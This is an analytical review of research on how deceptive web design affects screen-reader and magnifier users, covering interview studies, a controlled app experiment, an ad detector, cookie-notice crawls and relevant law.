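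One participant also suggested that missing some deceptive patterns "could be an advantage". So even the study with the fullest case for greater harm contains some support for the view that screen readers can protect people. The study cannot show how often this happens, because people cannot describe a trick they never came across.

### Barriers that nobody may have intended

Lewis and colleagues set out to study deliberate tricks and how accessibility barriers made them worse. They did not expect participants to describe ordinary coding faults as deceptive in themselves. The dental website had one such fault. Its owner probably did not want patients to submit forms they meant to cancel, and a sighted patient would not have known anything was wrong.

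*Revealed or Reinforced* (Stanczyk, Tran and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study with a purpose-built app, uses the term accessibility-induced deception for cases where a missing label, poor reading order or similar barrier misleads the user, whether or not anyone intended it. Intended and unintended features often occur together. When an unlabelled, pre-ticked box adds someone to a mailing list, the site chose to tick it, probably to get more subscribers, but the missing label may be an accident. Screen-reader users experience the two as one thing and usually can't tell which part was deliberate.

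Not everyone would call an accidental obstacle deceptive. Harry Brignull, who introduced the term "dark pattern" in 2010, later defined it as an interface "carefully crafted" to trick users, as quoted in a presentation on the website of the Dutch consumer regulator ACM (2023). *Deceptive Pattern Outcomes*, an unsigned document about testing web pages, explicitly distinguishes deliberate deception from poor design and unintentional obstacles.

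Accessibility faults and deceptive design call for different responses, since a forgotten label needs a bug report and a deliberately hidden fee may warrant a fine. Treating them as the same would also make the definition too broad. Nearly half of the home pages in WebAIM's 2025 scan had unlabelled form fields, and if every such fault counted as a deceptive pattern, the term would hardly distinguish manipulative sites from careless ones.

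The opposing argument is that the user loses the same choice whether or not the fault was intended. Intent is also hard to prove, and a company that benefits from a fault has little reason to look for it. Lewis and colleagues make the case most strongly where the potential harm is well understood and already regulated, such as in cancelling a paid service or recognising an advertisement, and they do not call every missing label deceptive.

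### What the law says about intent

Lewis and colleagues point to two pieces of legislation that do not require intent to deceive. The first is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which describes dark patterns as practices that materially distort or impair people's ability to make free and informed choices, "either on purpose or in effect". That wording comes from the act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the binding articles.

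The second is a California privacy regulation, under which an interface is a dark pattern if it has the effect of substantially subverting or impairing a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The company's intent is "not determinative" but is still a factor. If the company did not intend the effect but knows about it and does not fix it, the interface may still be a dark pattern. Deliberate ignorance can also count against the company.

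The Dutch presentation quotes a shorter version of the California rule, apparently from an earlier draft, that applies "regardless of a business's intent". The version that Lewis and colleagues quote is more of a compromise, and it makes complaints particularly important. Suppose an unlabelled box on a sign-up form gives a company permission to sell the user's data. At first this could be an innocent mistake, but once a blind customer has reported it, the company knows about the problem and will find it much harder to defend leaving the box as it is.

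However, neither text clearly covers most of the cases participants described. The European wording covers online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which would not normally include a dentist's own website. The California rule is part of a set of privacy regulations, so it mainly concerns choices about personal data rather than restaurant tips or cancelled taxi rides. A minor labelling fault might also fall below the threshold each text sets, "materially" in one and "substantially" in the other.

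It is also unclear whose experience counts in judging whether a design is deceptive. A page might work well for nearly everyone and mislead only people who use screen readers, a case the quoted passages do not mention. Stanczyk and colleagues argue that regulators typically judge an interface without considering how people access it through assistive tools.

Accessibility rules offer another way to address deceptive design, since a page can break them even if nobody meant to deceive. One of Lewis and colleagues' participants pointed out that giving people too little time already conflicts with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard. But *Access Over Deception* (Pellkvist, Seaborn and Kojima, 2026) compared deceptive patterns with the guidelines and related legislation, and found the guidelines relevant to only three: countdown timers, media that plays automatically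 and hidden information.

A page can also meet accessibility standards and still mislead users. Virginia Tech's *New research exposes harmful digital ad practices* (2025) reports that 27% of the digital ads that met these standards in one study included misleading and potentially deceptive content. When a misleading button is properly labeled, blind users hear the same misleading words that sighted users see.

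### Accident or design?

One way to look for intent would be to check which controls have faults. If developers forget labels at random, "accept" buttons should lack them about as often as "close" buttons do. Lewis and colleagues' participants complained mainly about close buttons, unsubscribe links and other ways out. This may not be a sign of intent, because people interviewed about manipulation were more likely to mention faults that trapped them than faults that stopped them from buying something.

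This can also happen without any intent to deceive. As in the headphones checkout, when a developer carelessly leaves out labels, the "accept" button still gets one from the words on it, but a close button that is only a drawing of a cross gets none.

Evidence about cookie notices is ambiguous in the same way. Clarke and Mehrnezhad found that the sites with the greatest barriers for blind and low-vision users also gave them the least privacy protection after they rejected tracking, which they described as "demonstrating compounding harms". A company could produce this result by trying to wear people down or by not caring about accessibility and privacy.

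### Advertisements that blend in

An ad can mislead people about what it is even when its link works and has a sensible name. *Detecting Deceptive Dark-Pattern Web Advertisements for Blind Screen-Reader Users* (Kodandaram, Sunkara and colleagues, 2023) studies ads that resemble the content around them, such as a paid listing among search results.

They interviewed 18 blind people aged 22 to 66 who browsed the web for at least an hour a day. They excluded people with low vision who might use a magnifier, so their results are more specific to screen readers than those of Lewis and colleagues. The video interviews lasted about 45 minutes. Many participants shared their screens to demonstrate the problems they described, so the researchers did not have to rely only on participants' memories.

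| What participants reported | Number out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Ads made ordinary web tasks take longer | 16 |
| The position of ads considerably affected their browsing | 16 |
| They did not use an ad blocker | 15 |
| It was hard to tell where an ad ended | 12 |
| Ads that blended into the page often deceived them | 11 |

One example came from the travel website Kayak, where a list of flights included an ad for another travel company, Priceline, in much the same format as the real results. A sighted traveller could see the Priceline name, but the screen reader announced it only as "image". One participant said that on pages like this it always took her a while to realise she had chosen the wrong link, and by then she had wasted a lot of time listening.

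Some participants described more serious consequences of deceptive ads, including accidentally installing viruses, giving away personal information, buying the wrong products and booking hotels for the wrong dates. All 18 said they closed the browser once they realised they had opened an ad. Four also checked for downloaded files and deleted any they found.

Experience had made all the participants extra careful when they noticed an ad, and some would not open one unless a relative or trusted friend was with them. The paper gives the size of this group as both "two-thirds" of the participants and six people, which would be one third. Caution helps only after someone has recognised an ad, and the ads that caused the most trouble did not seem like ads.

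Only three people regularly used an ad blocker, and all three were experts. The 15 who did not use one mostly had trouble installing it or setting it up with a screen reader. Five had also become stuck when a website told them to turn their blocker off, because the message was inaccessible. Blockers also often miss promotions that a website places on its own pages, since they mainly work from lists of known advertising servers.

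### A detector for deceptive ads

Kodandaram and colleagues then built software to find these ads automatically. It searches a page's DOM for types of element that often contain ads and collects three kinds of information about each candidate:

- the meaning of its text, including any words inside images;
- the appearance of its images;
- a set of features that the researchers chose by hand, such as how closely the text resembles a summary of the page, how easy it is to read, whether the ad has ARIA attributes and how many times its link redirects.

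A neural network combines all of this and classifies the candidate as deceptive or not. To train it, the researchers collected 500 web pages and labelled the ads themselves. They used 600 deceptive ads and 600 others, and set aside 240 of the 1,200 for testing.

They measured the results with an F1 score, which combines precision (here, the share of flagged ads that really are deceptive) with recall, the share of the deceptive ads that the detector finds. The formula is:

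F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1 score. A detector that flagged every ad in the test would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.5, giving an F1 of about 0.67. The researchers' detector had a precision of 0.865 and a recall of 0.862, for an F1 of 0.86. With 120 deceptive ads in the test, that means roughly 17 missed ads and 16 false alarms.

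The researchers also tried the system on 20 web pages it had not seen before, where it scored 0.88. These pages had an average of two deceptive ads each, or about 40 in total, so a handful of different results would have changed the score noticeably. The paper's pseudocode does not match this score. It returns only the highest-scoring candidate on each page, so it would find at most 20 of the 40 or so ads and could not score above about 0.67. The version the researchers tested must have been able to flag more than one ad per page.

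Missing accessibility code was a fairly weak clue. Adding the ARIA feature to a simpler version of the detector raised its F1 from 0.795 to 0.809, and then adding readability raised it to 0.857. The researchers added the features in a fixed order, so these gains don't show exactly how much each one matters, but they suggest that the detector relied on more than coding faults. In one case, it missed an ad among travel search results, possibly because the ad had ARIA attributes and didn't redirect multiple times. A properly coded ad might therefore be harder to detect.

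The scores also measure agreement with the researchers' own idea of what was deceptive. No blind users judged the ads in the test, and the researchers had not yet built a tool to warn people about them. The detector shows that software can recognise many of these ads, but not that a warning would stop people from selecting them.

### What people remember, and what they miss

For *Deceptive Design And Disability*, a master's thesis at the University of Central Florida, Metz (2026) interviewed nine people with visual impairments. They described hidden fees, preselected add-ons, fake download buttons, repeated requests for permission and subscriptions that were hard to cancel. Some had paid unexpected charges.

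Metz found that how people coped depended on when they noticed the problem and whether they could still reverse it. They might check the total before paying, untick a box, abandon the purchase, unsubscribe later or ask someone for help. This helps explain why a missing label can do so much harm. A listener who first learns of a charge from a bank statement can no longer use the easier solutions. However, Metz also attributes some of the failures to reduced visual clarity, which affects people who are looking at the page, so the thesis is better evidence about visual impairment in general than about screen readers.

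These three studies interviewed 43 people in total and relied largely on what they could remember. They cannot show how common the problems are, as Lewis and colleagues acknowledge about their own work. Interviews could miss some of the most effective tricks, because people may not have noticed they were deceived. They could also overestimate deception, because someone who has just heard an explanation of sneaking or obstruction may start to see a frustrating website as manipulative. The interviews cannot show which effect is larger.

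CCI's *Tackling Dark Pattern-Induced Online Deception of People with Visual Disabilities* describes a planned follow-up, led by one of Kodandaram's co-authors, in which researchers would interview 50 blind and low-vision people and collect examples from popular websites. The larger sample would produce a wider range of cases, but the published plan does not include sighted participants.

Without a sighted comparison group, the studies also can't measure how much worse deceptive design is for people who use screen readers. Lewis and colleagues describe the harms as disproportionate, and one of their participants estimated that a sighted person could enter a name and email address in 20 seconds, whereas the participant had to check every letter. The estimate may well be right, but nobody timed the task. Sighted people also end up on mailing lists they didn't mean to join and click on ads that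 look like search results.

In some cases, anyone can confirm by inspecting the page's code that a screen-reader user gets less information than a sighted user. Two buttons may read "submit" and "cancel" on the screen but both be labeled "submit" in the code, or a screen reader may announce a company's name as "image". Other cases are less clear. One participant complained that food delivery services sometimes preselected a 20% or 25% tip, so customers had to go back and look. A sighted customer in a hurry could easily miss that too, and a screen reader that announced the selected tip might make it easier to notice.

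## The view that the effect depends on the pattern and the tool

A screen reader might help with a pre-selected tip and still make it harder to cancel a subscription. The people Lewis, Martinez and colleagues interviewed had often met tricks and coding faults together, so it is hard to tell what each had contributed. Stanczyk and colleagues therefore built their own app, fixed the accessibility faults they could find, and watched people use it. They concluded that the effect depends on both the pattern and the tool. Speech exposed some of the manipulation, but more often the participants' tools made it harder to get past.

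### Signing up and getting out

The app, SocialGram, imitated a social network. The study took place in Germany with 18 people, nine of them blind and nine with low vision. Eleven used a screen reader and seven used magnification. The tool did not always match the person's eyesight. Three of the screen-reader users had low vision, and one magnifier user described himself as blind, with 2% of his sight left.

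Each participant created an account, liked or commented on a post, and then deleted the account. The sign-up process contained three deceptive patterns:

- Bad defaults: the app had already selected the most expensive subscription, at $15.99 a month.
- Forced action: nobody could continue without accepting both the terms and conditions and the subscription plan.
- False hierarchy: some subscription buttons stood out, while the alternatives were smaller.

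The deletion process contained three more:

- Obstruction: deletion took several confirmations, and the user had to type "DELETE" in capitals. The researchers drew on an analysis of Amazon's cancellation process, known as the "Iliad Flow".
- Nagging: the app kept suggesting alternatives such as pausing the account.
- Confirmshaming, which means using guilt or shame to steer a choice: one message warned, "All your memories will be lost".

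The researchers labelled every control and checked the reading order by hand so that they would be testing these patterns rather than the effects of missing labels. They then tested the app with four people, three of them blind or with low vision. They found unlabelled back buttons and a keyboard that sometimes covered the input fields, and fixed these problems before the main study.

The repairs did not remove every fault. One screen-reader user said that switches sometimes came before their labels and sometimes after, and that some images had no description. A magnifier user found the checkboxes underneath the main registration button. Stanczyk and colleagues also list accessibility-induced deception among the mechanisms they observed. So ordinary faults caused some of the trouble in the study, although probably much less than on a typical website.

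### What speech changed

The clearest case of a screen reader exposing a trick involved the paid plan. One participant noticed the default because the speech indicated that the button was not on "free". The screen reader also announced the plan's text as a button, although the text did not look selectable.

Speech had a less obvious effect on false hierarchy. The screen reader announced the prominent and smaller options in the same tone and at the same speed. One participant said "Everything sounded the same to me" and that they couldn't tell what was important. Stanczyk and colleagues classify this as strong amplification of the pattern because listeners lost the cues that show how a page ranks its options.

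That classification is open to question, because the designer also loses a means of persuasion, as with the bright button in the headphones checkout. But losing honest emphasis, such as a bold warning, makes the page harder to use. The plans people chose would help to show which effect mattered more, but the researchers did not report them.

Obstruction supports the idea of amplification much more strongly. At every extra screen, users had to listen to what was there, find the right button and check that pressing it had worked. One participant said that the screen reader "read everything", yet they still didn't know whether they had reached the button. Another was afraid to swipe in case a mistake sent them back to the beginning. A third said that with so many steps, a tired user could easily press "I have changed my mind" by accident. That mistake would keep the user as a customer even though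 nothing had persuaded them to stay.

Screen-reader users often skipped the guilt-inducing messages. They concentrated on the task and reacted when they heard the words "continue to delete". This could protect people from emotional pressure, but the test was weak. The account was fictional and only minutes old, so it held no memories to lose, and Stanczyk and colleagues acknowledge that confirmshaming therefore probably had less influence. Someone who skips such messages could also miss an important warning, such as a notice that deletion is permanent.

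### What magnification changed

Magnification preserved the visual emphasis but hid the surrounding content. One participant said that zooming in moved the whole display, so they lost what they were looking for. The same person at first missed the instruction to type "DELETE", which was at the bottom in small blue letters. Pop-ups were tiring because users had to zoom and search again each time one appeared, and one participant paid less attention to the content and just tried to get through.

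Colour could still mislead these participants. The "I changed my mind" option was blue, which one of them associated with confirming an action. Another option below it seemed to be grey. A screen-reader user would not have received that cue. However, magnification helped people read small print and check which options were selected.

### Who noticed which pattern

After finishing the tasks, participants heard a statement describing each pattern and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". The researchers counted only "yes" as recognition.

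| Pattern | Screen reader (of 11) | Magnification (of 7) | Total (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced action | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Obstruction | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Nagging | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Confirmshaming | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| False hierarchy | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Bad defaults | 4 | 2 | 6 |

People mostly noticed the patterns that got in their way. The pre-selected plan did not stop anyone, and it came last.

That result limits the claim that screen readers reveal defaults. Only four of the 11 screen-reader users (36%) reported noticing the pre-selected plan, compared with two of the seven magnifier users (29%). The 95% confidence interval for the screen-reader figure runs from about 11% to 69%, so the study was too small to detect even a fairly large difference between the tools. Speech exposed the default for at least one person, but the study does not show that it usually does so.

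Hearing a default setting read aloud helps only if the user reaches the control, notices its state and realises that the app made the choice. To be counted in this study, users also had to remember the default after deleting the account. The other seven may have missed any of these steps.

Sighted people miss defaults too. In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021) showed ten interfaces to 406 adults in the United Kingdom, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Respondents saw each image for 10 to 40 seconds, then described anything in it that might influence them. For the two interfaces with pre-selected options, 40% and 38% fully identified the manipulation. Those figures are close to the 36% among the screen-reader users, but the tests were very different. The British respondents knew they were looking for manipulation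 and had to describe it in their own words, while the German participants were busy with a task and later only had to agree with a description. The similar figures therefore can't show that the two groups are equally good at noticing defaults, though they don't suggest that screen-reader users have a large advantage.

The questionnaire has other weaknesses. It tested for false hierarchy with the statement that one option "was visually more prominent and influenced my selection". Someone who noticed a bright button and ignored it should have answered "no", so the low total of seven "yes" answers may partly reflect resistance. It is also unclear what the five screen-reader users who answered "yes" had in mind, since a screen reader's speech does not convey visual prominence. Some had a little sight, and others may have been thinking of the confusing order of the controls.

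Every participant used the version with all six patterns, so the study cannot show how many people would have agreed with the same statements about an app without them.

### Noticing a pattern and resisting it

A person notices a pattern when they realise that the design is pushing them. They resist it when they end up with the choice they wanted anyway. People can notice a pattern and still be unable to resist it. In the forced-action task, 17 of the 18 participants noticed that they had to accept several things at once, but none of them could refuse and still complete the task.

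Obstruction had almost the opposite result. Sixteen people noticed it, and everyone in the analysis got past it, because the researchers included only people who had completed both tasks. They excluded three others for unfinished tasks or incomplete answers. If any of those three gave up during deletion, the study left out the people on whom obstruction worked best.

Participants could also resist a deceptive pattern without noticing it. Someone who always looks for the free plan might select it without realising that the app had preselected the paid one. Counting how many people left the paid plan selected would have tested more directly whether speech protected them, although the account was fictional, so leaving it selected would have cost them nothing.

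Mildner, Fidel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD*, measured both things separately. They had 135 people use a mock social network in versions with and without deceptive patterns. ADHD, or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, affects attention and impulse control, so the researchers wanted to know whether people who have it are more susceptible. They found no significant difference between the groups in recognising the patterns, but the groups chose differently:

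| Group | Chose the free plan, plain version | Chose the free plan, deceptive version |
|---|---|---|
| People with ADHD | 91% | 87% |
| People without ADHD | 97% | 67% |

A questionnaire alone would not have shown this difference. The people with ADHD did not always resist better, though, and they entered more optional personal data than the others. Hardly anyone resisted one pre-ticked box. In the deceptive version, 67 of 68 people agreed to upload their contacts, compared with 29 of 67 in the plain version. Participants were playing a made-up person, so sharing contacts had no consequences for them, but this was true in both versions and cannot explain the gap.

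The British survey also suggests this, although it measured only how likely people thought they were to be influenced, not how they behaved. Respondents who spotted more patterns rated themselves as slightly less likely to be influenced, but general awareness of online manipulation made no difference on average. The ratings also varied by pattern. Most respondents (71%) spotted the message that shamed people for refusing, and respondents overall rated it the least likely to influence them. Even more (84%) spotted a message about high demand for hotel rooms, but respondents rated its influence much higher.

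*All in one stroke?* (2021), a related paper on the same survey, argues that these differences call for different remedies. Drawing attention to a default could help people who miss it, but pointing out that a deletion process is too long would do little for someone who already knows this and still has to finish it.

### Does amplification mean more than slowness?

Stanczyk and colleagues introduce the term assistive amplification for the process by which the way an assistive tool works increases a user's exposure to a deceptive pattern, or the effort of resisting it. In their introduction they also apply it to tools revealing patterns, but their formal definition covers only the harmful direction, and that is the more useful sense. Their main numerical evidence is the time people took:

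| Task | Screen reader, average minutes | Magnification, average minutes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | 14.3 | 11.1 | 1.3 |
| Deletion | 13.4 | 7.8 | 1.7 |

If a screen reader slowed everything by the same proportion, the two ratios should be about equal. The larger ratio for deletion fits the idea that speech makes a long series of confirmations especially slow. But sign-up also contained deceptive patterns and required more typing, and the deletion task included finding the settings page. Any of these could explain the difference in the ratios.

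The difference in deletion times is unlikely to be due to chance. If the published margins are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 2.7 to 8.4 minutes. The interval for sign-up includes zero, ranging from screen-reader users being about half a minute faster to their being seven minutes slower.

The phones are another possible cause. Everyone in the study used an Android phone, but ten of the 11 screen-reader users normally used an iPhone, compared with only two of the seven magnifier users. Those ten had to switch from VoiceOver to TalkBack, which has different gestures, and a short warm-up would not have replaced years of practice. Participants did keep their usual type of tool, as Stanczyk and colleagues say, but most of the screen-reader users were using an unfamiliar product.

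Eight sighted people also did the tasks without assistive tools. The researchers recruited them less formally, did not pay them, and present their times only as context. This small group cannot show how much of the extra time came from using a screen reader, let alone how much came from the deceptive patterns.

Ordinary tasks also take longer with a screen reader. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) compared eight sighted people with eight blind or low-vision people on 60 computer tasks, none of them designed to deceive. The blind and low-vision participants took 2.28 times as long, and they tended to repeat an action to confirm that it had worked before moving on.

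Part of this extra time comes from how the software moves through a page. *Spatial Organization Is Accessibility Structure* (2026) compared TalkBack with SeeR, an experimental screen reader that lets people move through a hierarchy of groups on the screen. Ten people averaged 58 seconds per task with TalkBack and 38 with SeeR. Since the same people used both, their eyesight cannot explain the difference.

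These results create a problem for one of Stanczyk and colleagues' proposals, which is to treat large gaps in time between users with and without assistive tools as a possible sign of manipulation. If honest tasks already take more than twice as long, a large gap would flag a great many honest pages. The useful comparison is between a deceptive page and a plain version of the same page:

amplification ratio = (deceptive time ÷ plain time, with a screen reader) ÷ (deceptive time ÷ plain time, by sight)

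A ratio above 1 would mean the pattern slows screen-reader users by a larger proportion than sighted users. A ratio of 1 would mean the pattern only adds steps, which screen-reader users complete at their usual slower pace. Nobody can calculate the ratio from this study because it had no plain version.

Even a ratio of 1 could be enough to change what people do. Suppose that accepting an offer takes one step and refusing it takes six, at ten seconds a step for a sighted person. Refusing takes a minute. For a screen-reader user who needs 2.28 times as long, it takes about two minutes and 17 seconds. If both would give up after a minute and a half, the sighted person gets out and the screen-reader user doesn't. The tool slows both choices by the same proportion, but the designer has put most of the steps on one side. (Whether an AI agent would notice the default, or has any similar limit on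 its patience, is a separate matter.)

In cases like this, assistive amplification mostly means ordinary slowness combined with a lopsided design. The term is still useful because it draws attention to the lopsidedness, which can deprive listeners of the choice on top of the time they would lose to any slow form.

The term adds more where the tool changes what the user finds out. A magnifier user who never pans to the refusal option may not learn that it exists. A screen-reader user who presses "I have changed my mind" out of tiredness keeps an account they meant to delete. Timing alone would show both people as quick, so an experiment on amplification would also have to record which choices people made and whether they intended them.

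## Whether misleading pages are also harder to read without sight

The disagreement between the three views depends partly on whether pages that push people towards a choice also tend to be badly coded. If a site makes "accept" stand out visually but labels all its buttons clearly, a screen reader drops the emphasis and leaves the listener with a fair choice. If such sites also tend to have vague labels and a poor reading order, the listener avoids the emphasis but finds the options harder to follow.

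Researchers have measured this on cookie notices, the pop-ups that ask visitors to let a site store small files in their browser, often to track them for advertising. Nearly all of these notices ask for the same decision, and to be fair under UK data protection law, they should make refusing as easy as accepting.

### Forty-six popular websites

In *Invisible, Unreadable, and Inaudible Cookie Notices* (2023), Clarke, Mehrnezhad and Toreini tested 46 of the UK's most visited websites with two screen readers, NVDA and its paid rival JAWS, between April and October 2022. Thirty-five of the sites had a cookie notice.

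| Result | NVDA (of 35) | JAWS (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| The screen reader could read the notice | 29 | 34 |
| It read the notice as soon as the page loaded | 20 | 22 |
| The keyboard could operate the notice | 27 | 29 |
| The notice had a title | 19 | 19 |
| The buttons made sense on their own | 5 | 11 |

Both columns describe the same notices, so the differences come from the software. On some sites JAWS read out extra text attached to a button, so the listener heard more than a sighted visitor could see. For example, it read a button that showed only "Accept all" as "Accept the use of cookies and other data for the purposes described". On Reddit, neither screen reader could read the notice at all. PayPal's notice came after the body of the page, where a listener could easily miss it, even though the page scored 100% on Google's automated accessibility checker.

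The researchers also judged 21 of the 35 notices unfair under their reading of the law, because the notices had no direct way to refuse or made "agree" stand out. But they reported the legal and accessibility results separately and did not check whether the same sites failed on both.

They also surveyed 100 people in the UK who used assistive technology, including 50 who used magnification and 42 who used a screen reader. Forty-seven said they agreed to cookie notices and 34 said they declined. One in five agreed when they would have preferred to do something else. When asked to describe any problems with notices in their own words, 59 said they had had none, but 79 recognised at least one problem from a list. When asked why they might be unable to respond to a notice, 37 gave technical reasons and 16 suspected malice. One respondent thought sites were "trying to force you to accept by pretending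 it's broken". Like the interview studies, the survey had no sighted group for comparison.

### Recording a screen reader on 2,061 sites

In May 2026, Clarke and Mehrnezhad ran a much larger test using software in place of a human tester. They took 3,000 addresses from a global popularity ranking: the top 1,000, another 1,000 at random from the next 9,000, and 1,000 from further down. A program opened each page in Chrome with NVDA running, and an add-on recorded all of NVDA's speech output. The program restarted NVDA for every page to clear text from the last one. Where it found a cookie notice, it tried accepting and rejecting cookies on separate visits, and counted the requests each page sent to known trackers.

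The crawl took more than 12 days. It reached 2,061 sites and found notices on 1,058 of them. It did not reach another 939 addresses, mostly for technical reasons. Many of these belonged to internet infrastructure that has no pages for visitors.

| Test | What a site needed in order to pass | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A word such as "cookie", "consent" or "privacy" anywhere in the speech | 95% |
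| Keyboard | A control in a dialog that the keyboard could reach or, failing that, one anywhere on the page with a word such as "accept" | 93% |
| Abbreviations | An explanation or link for each legal abbreviation, or no such abbreviations | 91% |
| Labels | At least one accept or reject button with a word such as "cookies", "data" or "consent" | 42% |
| Announced on load | No more than 30 words before the first cookie-related word | 39% |
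| Title | At least one heading with a cookie-related word | 37% |

These tests are rough. A "Privacy policy" link at the foot of the page would be enough to pass the first, so 95% is probably too high. The label test is too strict in places. "Accept all", the most common accept button, fails it while "Consent" passes, even though someone who hears "Accept all" and then "Reject all" can tell them apart. A button can therefore fail the test and still have a label. Many of the people Lewis and colleagues interviewed were misled by buttons with no label, which the crawl did not count separately.

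NVDA could take a long time to reach a cookie notice. On the typical site, it spoke 165 words before the first cookie-related one, which takes about 50 seconds at 200 words a minute.

### Notices that push "accept"

The researchers judged that 530 of the 1,058 notices (50%) broke at least one requirement of UK law. Of these, 346 had no direct way to refuse, and 184 had one but made "accept" stand out. The count may include sites that are not subject to UK law, since the ranking was global. It also leaves out sites that offered a fair choice and then ignored it, because the researchers judged only the design of the notices.

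The program compared the buttons' colour, weight, spacing and order to detect visual emphasis. It found that 353 of the 1,002 notices offering a choice (35%) emphasised "accept". Excluding the 29 notices whose only button was "accept", the share is 33%.

The table compares these notices with the ones that gave the options equal weight. The figures marked "about" are worked out from the published effect sizes.

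| Test | "Accept" emphasised (353) | Equal weight (649) | Effect size, V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 33% | about 50% | 0.16 |
| Keyboard | 90% | about 97% | 0.14 |
| Announced on load | 46% | about 35% | 0.11 |
| Title | 33% | 42% | 0.09 |

V, or Cramér's V, measures how closely two things go together, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect one. For a comparison like this one:

V = √(χ² ÷ n)

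χ² measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and n is the number of notices. By a common rule of thumb, a V of 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. V² gives the share of the variation that the connection accounts for, which is under 3% even for labels. All four results are statistically significant, but with 1,002 notices, even a V of just over 0.06 would be significant.

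A vague label is a poor sign that a notice is misleading. About 42% of the notices that failed the label test emphasised "accept", but so did about 27% of those that passed.

One of the four results also goes the other way, with screen-reader users hearing the notices that emphasised "accept" sooner than the fairer ones. Clarke and Mehrnezhad suggest that simple banners come earlier in a page's code than complex full-screen dialogs. Their figures on position don't support this very well. Notices in the middle of the screen were more often full-screen dialogs, yet they passed the test most often, at 45%, compared with 34% to 37% for those at the top, bottom or corner. Differences that size could be chance.

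### Notices that break the law

The gaps were wider between the notices that met the legal requirements and those that did not:

| Test | Compliant (528) | Non-compliant (530) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 54% | 31% |
| Keyboard | 98% | 88% |
| Title | 41% | 33% |
| Readable | 96% | 94% |
| Abbreviations | 92% | 91% |
| Announced on load | 39% | 40% |

The paper gives no effect sizes for this comparison, but the percentages imply a V of about 0.23 for labels, 0.20 for the keyboard, 0.08 for titles and close to zero for the other three.

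Part of the gap in labels comes from the test itself, which passes a notice if any one of its accept or reject buttons names its subject. Every compliant notice has both buttons, but only 184 of the 530 non-compliant ones do. If every button had the same independent chance of passing, a chance of about 25% would produce the non-compliant group's 31% and would give the compliant group about 43%. Having a second button could therefore explain about half the gap.

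A site's popularity may explain some of the rest. The pass rate for labels fell from 51% among the top 1,000 sites to 27% in the least popular group, which also had more notices that offered no choice. Less popular sites also had more notices in languages other than English, and the label test searched mostly for English words.

Non-compliant sites also averaged nearly twice as many contrast errors, 36.0 per page compared with 18.5. Those errors affect people with low vision who look at the page, but they don't change what a screen reader speaks.

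Clarke and Mehrnezhad call the connection between legal failings and poor accessibility "systemic", but the effects they report are too small and uneven to justify that word. Their figures better support their statement elsewhere in the paper that legal compliance "cannot reliably predict the accessibility of the underlying page".

### Tracking after a refusal

Refusing cookies made a large difference to privacy. Pages sent an average of 43 requests to trackers before the program touched the notice, 219 after it accepted and 45 after it refused. The researchers then compared the 602 sites where refusal worked, according to whether they passed each accessibility test:

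| Test | Typical requests, passed | Typical requests, failed | Published effect size, r | Chance that a failing site sends more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 16 | 24 | 0.17 | 60% |
| Abbreviations | 16 | 28 | 0.12 | 62% |
| Announced on load | 16 | 22 | 0.10 | 56% |
| Readable | 17 | 42 | 0.08 | 63% |
| Title | 16 | 19 | 0.02 | 51% |

The last column converts r into the approximate chance that a randomly chosen site that failed the test sends more tracker requests than a randomly chosen site that passed, so 50% would mean no connection. The paper calls r a rank-biserial correlation, which would translate directly into this chance, but the published p-values and group sizes fit a different measure (the z-score divided by the square root of the number of sites).

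On every test, the sites that failed tracked more than those that passed, which supports the claim that poor accessibility and poor privacy go together, but the connection is weak. Guessing that the site with the vaguer labels tracks more would be right about six times in ten. The widest gap, for notices that NVDA could not read, comes from only 21 sites, and the difference for titles could easily be chance. The comparison also leaves out the sites where the program could not refuse, which may include some of the worst.

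Clarke and Mehrnezhad also report a result about notice complexity that is harder to interpret. They estimated a notice's complexity from the change in the number of ARIA-marked elements after the program accepted cookies. More complex notices went with somewhat fewer tracker requests (a rank correlation of −0.26), and they interpret complexity as a sign that a site takes the law seriously. But by the same measure, non-compliant notices were on average more than twice as complex as compliant ones.

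### Advertisements with misleading descriptions

The 27% figure for misleading ads that Virginia Tech publicised comes from *Accessibility Issues in Ad-Driven Web Applications* (Amjad, Danish and colleagues, 2024), which examined ads on 5,000 news sites. About three-quarters of the sites had at least one accessibility fault in their ads. The researchers also looked at 9,827 ad images that had alternative text, and the 27% is the share whose text matched the picture poorly. One ad showed shoes on a bench, but its text read like a news headline about foxes stealing footwear from campers, and nothing in the text indicated that it was an ad.

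An image-recognition model, rather than a person, scored how well the text matched the picture. A low score shows that the text does not describe the picture, but it does not show that the text deceived anyone. A sighted visitor may have seen the same headline beside the photo. The study also did not test whether misleading ads had more coding faults than honest ones.

### The pages that text-reading agents meet

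An agent that reads the accessibility tree receives largely the same labels that NVDA spoke in the crawl. On more than half of the sites with notices, no accept or reject button had a label saying what was being accepted or rejected, so an agent would also need to read the surrounding text. On nearly one in five sites, closing the notice also removed the page's only "main" region from the tree, because the notice contained it. That region marks where the main content is.

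Two pages that look identical can give an agent different text. Yeung, Kohno and Roesner (2024), in *Analyzing the (In)Accessibility of Online Advertisements*, saved the accessibility trees of 8,097 ads and found many images and links without text. In their example, a clickable photo of a flower can carry the description "White flower" if the developer inserts it as an image. If the developer adds it as a CSS background instead, the tree may contain only an unnamed link.

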